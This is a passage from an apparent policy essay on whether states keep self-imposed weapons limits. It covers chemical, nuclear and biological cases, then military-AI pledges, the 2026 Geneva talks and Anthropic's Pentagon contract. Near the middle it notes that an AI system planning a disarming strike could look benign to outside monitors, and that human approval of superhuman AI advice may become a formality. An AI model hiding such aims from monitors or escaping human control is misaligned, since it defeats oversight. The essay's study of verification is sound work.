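The first two results come from Sagan and Valentino's own summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the third comes from Stanford News (2017). Approval is a weaker measure of support than preference, because someone can approve of a president's decision while preferring a different one. The 11-percentage-point gap between the equally deadly strikes suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such. But most people in both groups were willing to kill five civilians for every American soldier saved.

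Other researchers doubt that the results show what people really believe. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* describes how researchers who objected to forcing people to choose between two unacceptable options replicated the study with 2,500 Americans. Participants who first read ethical and legal arguments were much less willing to target civilians, and those who could explain their views in their own words gave more nuanced answers. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, quoted on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, reports that 83% of Americans consider using nuclear weapons a violation of international law, unchanged since 2017. Many of these people must therefore be willing to support an act they believe is illegal, at least when a survey presents it as the way to save American troops.

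*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), which draws on several years of experiments with versions of the Iran scenario, finds that people have no general attitude to using nuclear weapons in war. Their preferences depend heavily on context and the individual, which is a reason not to count on leaders to behave predictably in a deep crisis. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay, argues more basically that the survey research has theoretical flaws that limit what it can explain about non-use. Results from outside the United States are less alarming. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that Russians' support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, despite their government's threats.

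Ordinary citizens do not order nuclear strikes. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, found that American military officers and strategists were significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the American public. Members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the professionals. But officials also respond to public opinion. In a survey in late 2024 and early 2025, American government employees in policy roles read a scenario in which Iran had attacked American troops with chemical weapons. When told that 81% of the public favored a nuclear response, 57% were likely to recommend one, compared with 34% when told that 81% were opposed.

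### Gas: withheld from some enemies and used on others

Diplomats at the Hague Conference of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had built one. Price and Tannenwald write that they accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. Germany released chlorine in the trenches during the First World War and argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

The failed ban still helped later diplomats, who could present their proposals as a return to an existing rule. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed through a complete ban on using gas first, although a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating it like any other weapon. That agreement never took effect, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 copied its ban. Luck also helped, because chemical companies and supporters of gas warfare frightened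 people into wanting a ban when they wildly exaggerated the danger of new gases to win tariffs and save their military departments.

In the Second World War, the main European enemies all had poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies. The United Nations' *Disarmament* guide notes that gas was less efficient than conventional weapons because a change of wind could blow it back on the attackers, but Price and Tannenwald argue that armed forces often judged gas useful and that experts never settled the question. Fear of retaliation clearly mattered. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *The History of Chemical Warfare* credits a "balance of terror," along with civil defense and other factors. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its leaders wrongly suspected the Allies had them too.

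Historians usually also cite public revulsion, reinforced by the Geneva Protocol, and armies' lack of readiness to fight with gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that the stigma helps explain this lack of readiness, because it had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. They also ask why leaders dreaded retaliation with gas more than with firebombs, which they risked every night.

Their best evidence is that the United States did not use gas in the Pacific against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels, where it would have been extremely effective and where, in their account, Japan posed no threat of retaliation. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first. In the spring of 1945, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, raised the possibility of using it, but Japan surrendered before an invasion of its main islands could put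 the promise to its hardest test.

People who could not retaliate with gas had no such protection. Spain and France gassed Berber rebels in Morocco in the 1920s. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China. Germany, which withheld gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, murdered millions of people in gas chambers. SIPRI finds that Italy seems to have started using gas after an Ethiopian offensive cut some of its supply lines, while Italian aircraft controlled the sky. Italy had joined the Geneva Protocol, and its breach was widely known. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in person. The League had already imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but they left out oil, and it lifted them within weeks of his speech.

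Governments could also justify the difference. The 1899 declaration applied only to wars between the countries that signed it, which saw themselves as the civilized world, and Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilized nation. By the 1980s, it had become harder to defy the rule openly. Iraq gassed Iranian troops but did not admit it until the last year of the war, when it said it supported the ban in general and was defending its territory. It also gassed thousands of its own Kurdish citizens at Halabja in 1988. The stigma had changed how the Iraqi government talked about gas but did not stop it from using gas on people who could not strike back.

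### The test moratorium of 1958–61

The next case concerns developing weapons rather than using them. In March 1958, just after completing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain finished their own series and stopped that autumn, as negotiations on a permanent ban began. After two final Soviet explosions in early November, all three countries held back from testing for almost three years without a treaty.

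The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up something valuable when they paused nuclear testing in 1958, since designers needed tests to develop new warheads. Any of the three could resume at short notice, and the only penalty was the threat that the others would follow. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. France, which had made no promise to stop testing, tested its first bomb in 1960.

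On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country would resume nuclear testing. It set off the first bomb two days later and more than 50 in just over two months, including the largest in history. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been working on it during the moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks.

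Outsiders could see the breach at once, at least in the atmosphere, but not the preparations for it. The side that sincerely kept the limit therefore fell behind before it knew the other side had abandoned it.

The binding limit that followed was narrower than the moratorium. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for underground tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where checking for tests required intrusive inspection.

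A later moratorium lasted much longer. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 and did not resume for more than three decades, though the Senate rejected a treaty that would have made the halt permanent. The country already had data from more than a thousand tests and increasingly good computer simulations, so it had much less need for new tests.

### Biological weapons and the secret Soviet program

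In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and keep only defensive research. The country then destroyed its stocks. No enemy or treaty forced this decision, so it is the clearest case here of a self-imposed limit.

The United States also gave up little by renouncing biological weapons. Germs act slowly and can spread to the attacker's own side, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers worried that cheap biological weapons would be most useful to poorer countries, which might copy an American program. Renouncing them discouraged the spread of a weapon that could threaten the United States more than help it.

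The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its program, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but little inside evidence until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the truth only in 1992.

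Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was cheating too. Nixon's restraint was real, but nobody could verify it, so it did not reassure the Soviet officials who most needed to be convinced. Both governments had accepted the same unenforced legal duty, and the Soviet Union, which expected to gain from the weapon, broke it.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

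On September 27, 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides withdrew thousands of weapons without a treaty or inspections.

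Bush acted this way partly because negotiations would have been too slow. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and its short-range weapons were scattered across several republics, where both leaders feared a local commander or a new government might seize them. By May 1992 Russia had collected all of these weapons from the other republics.

The weapons had also lost most of their purpose. The United States had deployed many of them to stop an invasion of West Germany by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which had dissolved that July. Both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither became vulnerable to attack. The United States could never verify how much Russia had done, and later accused it of failing to complete its part.

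| Case | Usefulness | Could the target retaliate? | Could others see a breach? | Who decided? | How long did it last? | What sustained or ended it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monopoly, 1945–49 | Large, but few bombs | Yes, with conventional forces | Yes | Truman | Four years | Limited military gain, growing moral doubts; a Soviet test ended the monopoly |
| Nuclear non-use since 1945 | Varied | Often | Yes | Leaders of nuclear states | Since August 1945 | Deterrence, few good uses, taboo |
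| Gas among the main European enemies | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Wartime leaders | The whole war | Fear of retaliation, stigma, unready armies |
| Gas in Ethiopia and China | High against unprotected people | No | Yes, but the penalties were weak | Italian and Japanese leaders | They did not hold back | Nothing effective stopped them |
| Test moratorium | High | Rivals could resume testing | Explosions mostly, preparations no | Eisenhower, Macmillan, Khrushchev | Almost three years | Khrushchev resumed in a crisis |
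| US biological weapons | Low | Yes | Poorly | Nixon | Since 1969 | Little reason to want them back |
| Soviet biological weapons | High, in Soviet eyes | Yes | Poorly | Soviet leaders | They did not hold back | Defectors and the Soviet collapse exposed the program |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Low by then | Yes | Partly | Bush, Gorbachev, Yeltsin | Decades for the US, uncertain for Russia | Shared fear of losing control of the weapons |

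### How much can these cases prove?

States held back longest when the weapon was of little use or retaliation was likely, and only briefly or not at all when they expected a real gain and thought they could escape punishment. Moral revulsion seems to have mattered in cases between these extremes. It helps explain why the United States did not use gas against the Japanese or nuclear weapons in Korea, where the gains would have been moderate and retaliation uncertain or weak.

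Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and they are not independent, since the same few governments made most of the decisions. They are also famous cases, which may make restraint look rarer or more common than it was. Historians write less about weapons that a government quietly never built, and breaches that stay secret are mistaken for restraint. If no insider had talked about the Soviet program, the Soviet Union would appear to have complied with the convention.

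Even the long record of nuclear non-use is weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been about 20%. The record makes a high annual risk unlikely, but it cannot show that the restraint is reliable.

### How superhuman AI differs

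Nixon could abandon biological weapons because the United States had little use for them. No government would abandon a technology as versatile as superhuman AI, so a self-imposed limit would have to allow the technology and rule out certain purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention sets this kind of limit, since it permits research on dangerous germs for medicine and defense. That exception also allowed Biopreparat to hide a weapons program inside a civilian organization. The convention is therefore the closest legal model for limiting the use of AI, but it is also the agreement in this group that a government broke most thoroughly.

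Such a limit would also be tested constantly, whereas leaders have faced serious decisions about nuclear weapons only in occasional crises. If a limit had a 99.9% chance of holding in each test, and the tests were independent, it would have about a 99% chance of surviving ten tests but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. One improper search of private messages does far less harm than one nuclear explosion, but repeated small breaches can become normal practice without anyone deciding to abandon the limit.

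Gas remained an exceptional weapon partly because armies never fully absorbed it into their training and plans. Armed forces and civilian agencies are already building AI into their ordinary work, so a leader who wanted to break a limit on its use would not have to wait for them to prepare.

Breaches would be harder to detect with AI than with nuclear or chemical weapons. Outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, and gas leaves casualties, but an AI system that has begun to plan a disarming strike may look the same from outside as one that plans deliveries. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set size in advance and allow monitoring of it. The records that prove compliance might also expose valuable secrets, and hiding those secrets leaves doubts about compliance. Better AI analysis catches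 more cheating but also extracts more secrets from the same data, which makes this conflict worse. The use of a system after training would also go unmonitored under such an agreement.

Superhuman AI has no obvious equivalent of a first nuclear detonation. A taboo may still be possible, since Tannenwald shows that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as bombs became smaller. A rule can also come before the weapon, as the 1899 ban on gas shells did. Campaigners could try to draw similar lines around particular uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons or designing pathogens. Governments already have selfish reasons to avoid those two uses, but not to give up using AI for surveillance or political control.

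Taboos also take time to form. The nuclear taboo took more than a decade, and it formed after photographs and survivors from Hiroshima had shown the world what the weapon did. If superhuman AI arrives as soon as the AI Futures Project thinks possible, people would have to stigmatize its worst uses before seeing them, while governments were discovering how valuable those uses could be.

Whether a leading state holds back also depends on how long it expects its lead to last. Daley thinks the United States and China might accept some monitoring as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because each would then value warning of what the other is doing. A state that expected a lasting monopoly would have no such interest, and Daley doubts it would have a comparable reason for restraint.

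## What have governments promised about military AI, and what have they refused to sign?

No government has superhuman AI, so none has had to decide whether to hold back from using it. But armed forces already use weaker AI to find targets, guide drones and plan strikes, and governments have made many promises about how they will use it. They made these promises while none had a large lead and each had reason to worry about what the others might do. If the leading powers refuse a limit under those conditions, they are unlikely to accept it once one of them is far ahead.

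Most of the promises concern autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Others concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promises range from remarks after a summit to a draft American statute. For each, it matters who can lift the limit and who decides what it means.

### The Pentagon's own rules

The United States has had a public policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The Pentagon rewrote the policy, Directive 3000.09, in January 2023. The current version requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each attack, although many people believe it does.

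How much human judgment is required depends mostly on the meaning of "appropriate." American officials said in a 2018 paper for United Nations talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the setting and the kind of fighting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who decides when and where to release a group of drones, and understands what they are likely to attack, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody sees the individual targets beforehand.

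The directive's firmest requirement is a review procedure. Senior officials must review a new autonomous weapon's design, testing and operator training plans before the Pentagon develops it and again before it is fielded. Some systems are exempt, including human-supervised defenses that shoot down missiles attacking a ship or base. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is when the Pentagon most wants the weapon, although lawyers must still examine it.

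The central standard has not changed since 2023, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These laws let a few legislators see what the Pentagon is doing but don't let them veto it. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that tests whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

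The pace of war may matter more than any change in policy wording. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), from the AI news summary site Bot Mutiny, cites a Guardian report that the American military struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. The Guardian, citing investigative media reports, added that the military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer working at that rate would have 3.6 seconds for each decision, and a team of 100 would have six minutes each. These systems are not autonomous weapons if a person approves the strikes. Six minutes may be enough for a simple case, but the Pentagon could cut that to six seconds without rewriting its policy.

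### A policy that Congress might turn into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put these rules into statute. Its draft of the defense bill for fiscal 2027 keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and explains what it should mean. People must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must give its controllers enough information to monitor it, and must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

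The draft is much more definite than the directive, but it still describes a person "on the loop" more than one "in the loop." It also requires weapons to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Defense Department policy. The department writes its own policy and rules of engagement, so it would keep control over part of the standard meant to bind it.

The draft's ban on letting AI make launch decisions has no such flexibility, and the idea has been supported by both parties since 2023. But software could still help choose the missiles' targets without the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed.

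The Arms Control Association finds the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in bills that several Democratic senators had introduced. Surveillance was also one of the issues in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic earlier in the year. At the same time, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI, and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

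As of mid-October, the committee's text had no legal force. To become law, it would have to pass the Senate, get through negotiations with the House, and then receive the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If enacted, it would be the first of these limits that a president could not lift alone, because only Congress could repeal it.

### Shared principles that few great powers now sign

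In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. Countries that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch them off. Much of this resembles policy the United States had already set for its own officials.

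The declaration is broader than the directive because it covers military AI in general, but it creates no legal duty and has no procedure for judging whether a country has kept its word. Any country that endorsed it can drop it by saying so or by ignoring it. The first version called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American government removed that sentence from the final version in November 2023, but kept the principle in its own nuclear policy.

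The Netherlands began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China endorsed a modest call to action. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint." In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

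Sources differ on whether Russia refused to sign. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, lists Russia with China, Israel and the United States as having refused. According to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, the organizers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, so it had no opportunity to sign at the summit. Kenya plans to host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

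The United States and China declined the REAIM declaration in A Coruña even though it had no legal force, which suggests that great powers don't accept every promise that nobody can enforce. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, who explained that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because a less conscientious enemy could exploit their restraint. The term fits military AI better than it fits loss of control, because an autonomous weapon that works as intended mainly harms the other side.

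In autumn 2025 the United States and Russia also voted against two nonbinding United Nations resolutions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved one on military AI by 166 votes to 5, and another on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. Both countries had already said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they voted against a text on the subject that others had written.

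Talks on military AI held in Geneva in 2026 also ended without an agreed response. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that many participants insisted that humans make the decisions about nuclear weapons. The proposals they considered included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people.

### What American and Chinese leaders have told each other

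The strongest joint statement by the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, is still their 2024 sentence on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. The White House published it after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. The two countries did not sign an agreement or set up a way to verify compliance, and either could abandon the position without breaking the law. But the sentence was public and specific enough for others to quote back to either government, and it concerned the military decision that leaders have the most personal interest in keeping for themselves.

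In autumn 2026 the United States and China talked about AI more often but put less in writing about its military uses. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A government whose AI system malfunctions might need such a channel to convince a rival quickly that it is not attacking, but the channel does not restrict what either government may build or use.

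Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China's account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

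If Bessent described it accurately, the new understanding is much broader than the 2024 sentence, since it applies to every military decision and not only nuclear ones. It is also much weaker, because there is no agreed text. Nobody can say whether a human who approves a list of 500 targets has "taken part," and either side could later deny that it had agreed to anything. This makes an official's account of a private conversation only slightly firmer than a leader's private intention.

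That same week, American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the two presidents' discussion of human control over autonomous weapons but remained reluctant to accept a treaty requiring such control.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Geneva meeting, held from November 16 to 21, 2026, was the Review Conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention was adopted in 1980 as a framework to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003.

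Starting in 2024, experts from the member countries spent 30 days in formal meetings discussing what rules for autonomous weapons might contain. On September 4, 2026, they adopted a report by consensus, with Russia and the United States taking part. At a preparatory meeting that month, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, listed what they had agreed, including a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement for human control and judgment, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility, according to an automatic transcript titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations). Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes and deletions at the last minute.

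The experts had agreed on this content "without prejudging its nature," so the Review Conference had to decide whether to make it law through a treaty.

Most countries wanted to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. On October 22, a group of 50 called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks*, 2026). Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable with a draft by 2028. A week later, 163 countries voted at the UN for a resolution that called on the CCW to begin negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

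That vote overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution mentioned only "an instrument," which might not be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to the legal news service Jurist. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also put the figure at around 100.

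Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The most detailed record of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who works for the Lex International Fund and openly favors a treaty. Løvold traced how the proposal changed from one draft to the next.

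| Time | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | A binding treaty as the goal, with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | The group might only keep talking |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Mostly restates existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
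| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | No longer necessarily a protocol |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Legal status left open, but some bans expected |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Legal status and content both left open |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. They still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the conference's final hours, and the majority dropped both terms.

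The change of verb attracted the most attention, but the loss of the noun was more important. "Elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019, at Russia's own urging, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in 2024. That committee was told to write a convention, whereas the CCW experts have been told only to produce an instrument, which need not be a treaty.

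The experts have 2027 and 2028 for this work, and will then recommend whether the result should be binding. Russia or the United States could block agreement among the experts, or later when the member countries meet to adopt the result. If a protocol passed both stages, it would bind only the countries that chose to join it. The CCW has no inspectors, so unless negotiators added some, even the treaty the majority wanted would have created a legal duty with little enforcement.

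Participants disagree about how much the United States contributed to this outcome. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia filibustered while American delegates looked for a text everyone could accept. Løvold says the two countries weakened the draft together and both got what they wanted. Both accounts could be true, because American delegates could have sincerely sought a consensus text while making sure it bound nobody.

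The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that is guardian of the Geneva Conventions, regretted that the conference did not agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Brazil's ambassador had warned on the last day that leaving with nothing would be terrible, and the compromise kept Russia and the United States in the talks. But for the next two years, each country remains free to decide how much human control its weapons need.

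### Why the opponents objected, and what others replied

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. Similarly, the United States largely favors letting each country impose its own controls in line with existing law, with voluntary international guidelines instead of a treaty.

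This argument is partly right. Armies may not attack civilians or strike indiscriminately with any weapon, and a government that releases an autonomous drone over a crowded market cannot escape that rule by blaming the software. But existing law does not settle how much a commander must know about what a weapon will attack, or how long it may search for targets alone. Austria wanted a treaty for this reason, warning that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said commanders must remain accountable because nobody can hold a machine responsible.

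The Russian delegate's statement supports Austria's point. He called human control important for ensuring compliance with the law, then said that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. If each government defines human control for itself, one accused of having too little can answer that it has met its own standard. Russia may not value the principle highly anyway. CIGI quotes a Russian diplomat who told a UN debate in May 2023 that many delegations saw human control as the priority, but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different."

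Opponents of a treaty also argue that autonomy could save civilian lives. Russia made this claim in September, and the United States had argued it in detail in 2018, suggesting that better sensors and guidance could reduce mistakes. This may well prove true of some weapons. The drones now killing civilians in Sudan and Ukraine are only semi-autonomous, so they are poor evidence either way. Hinds would object even if autonomous weapons did save lives, because she thinks it is wrong for an algorithm to determine who lives or dies and says better technology cannot fix this. Accuracy figures will therefore not settle her disagreement with people who judge weapons by the number of civilians they kill.

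The dispute about timing is easier to judge. The American proposal for five years of talks implied that the subject was not yet ready for law. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, replied that countries can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Brazil pointed out that armies are already using these weapons. After three years of work, the experts had also just agreed on a list of what a treaty could contain, so a shortage of ideas can't explain the delay.

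Even if every major government joined a treaty, it might not keep autonomous weapons from everyone else. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for binding rules, notes that individuals, armed groups and criminals can buy or build some of these weapons. She argues that this is why governments should act before the weapons spread, but a skeptical defense minister could cite the same fact as a reason to keep them.

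### Where China stands

China did not side with Russia and the United States in Geneva. In September it welcomed the experts' report, supported the "continuous development of rules" and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It was not among the five countries that voted against the UN resolution in October. At the conference, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny, China and Iran said they supported or were open to a new protocol.

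However, China's idea of what a protocol should ban may be very narrow. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, it described the weapons of concern as ones that operate without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately and can learn to do more than people expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, and a treaty based on that description would not cover a highly autonomous drone with an off switch.

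China also declined the REAIM declarations of 2024 and 2026, which suggests that it is selective about shared principles too. Because the CCW works by consensus, China could support negotiations in public while expecting Russia to block them. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it was relying on Russia to do so. The only way to find out would have been to start negotiating and see what China accepted.

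The positions of some American allies are also unclear. France and Germany joined the October call for a strict mandate, yet the Guardian later listed them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement. Britain had not joined the October call.

### Who decides what each promise means?

| Undertaking | Kind of limit | Who can lift it | Who interprets it |
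|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal directive | Pentagon leaders or the president | The Pentagon |
| Senate committee's rules | Domestic statute, if enacted | Congress | The Pentagon first, then Congress and possibly courts |
| Political Declaration | Public pledge | Each country that endorsed it | Each country |
| REAIM declarations | Public pledge | Each country that endorsed them | Each country |
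| Biden–Xi sentence, 2024 | Public pledge | Either government | Each government |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Spoken, with no agreed text | Either government | Whoever describes it |
| CCW mandate, 2027–28 | Agreement to draft something | It expires | All 128 parties, by consensus |

The leading military powers prefer limits they can interpret themselves. In September, Russia and the United States accepted a requirement for human control as long as it had no legal status, and in November they resisted steps that would have made it law. Both say that humans should keep control, but they objected mainly to letting other countries help decide what that means and complain when Russia or the United States falls short.

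A government might have good reasons for this. Diplomats who have never commanded a missile defense could write an unworkable rule, and a rival could sign it and ignore it. But the same behavior makes the government's voluntary limits harder to trust. A state that plans to keep its promise generally loses little by defining it clearly, unless the definition would expose secrets or rule out something the state expects to need.

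We can learn much less from this record about superhuman AI, because most of these limits apply when someone fires a weapon or orders a nuclear launch. A superhuman system could do most of its work earlier, by planning a campaign or designing the weapons, and a general who only approved its recommendations would still keep many of the promises above. That approval might become a formality if the system was usually right and the general could not follow its reasoning.

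The worst uses of superhuman AI also might not involve a weapon. None of the autonomous-weapons rules would stop a government from using it to watch its citizens, manipulate a foreign election or take over another country's computer networks. Campaigners and researchers have proposed treaties on superhuman AI itself, but no government has signed one.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

The newest proposal is for shared principles on the more powerful systems. On November 30, 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies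 to seek a "Manchester Compact." It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

The compact's reference to independent checks is its most promising part. Nothing the United States, China or Russia has accepted on military AI lets outsiders check whether they are complying. If the compact gave inspectors access to the most advanced systems, it would go well beyond a public pledge.

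Outside checks would be hard to achieve through the G20. The United States, China and Russia are all members, the group works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. The countries that resisted a binding rule on drones would therefore have to agree to outside checks on a far more valuable technology, or the checks would have to be vague enough for them to accept. Governments might also exempt their military systems entirely, as they often do in rules on AI.

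Britain could set an example by binding itself first. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a law in September. A British law would give other governments a definite text to copy, though it would not restrain Washington or Beijing. Burnham's successors could not lift its limits without Parliament's approval.

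## Can AI companies' own red lines restrain a government?

The American government buys its most advanced AI from private companies. A company can therefore try to impose limits that officials have not set for themselves, by refusing to sell its models for certain uses. Such a red line is a self-imposed limit that the company can drop at any time, but it is closer to a binding limit on the government, because officials cannot rewrite a signed contract alone. It restrains them only as long as they need that company's product.

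A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, showed what can happen when a company holds to its terms.

### A contract with two exceptions

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

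Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a copy running on a military system. If officers had broken the terms, the company could have learned of it only from someone else.

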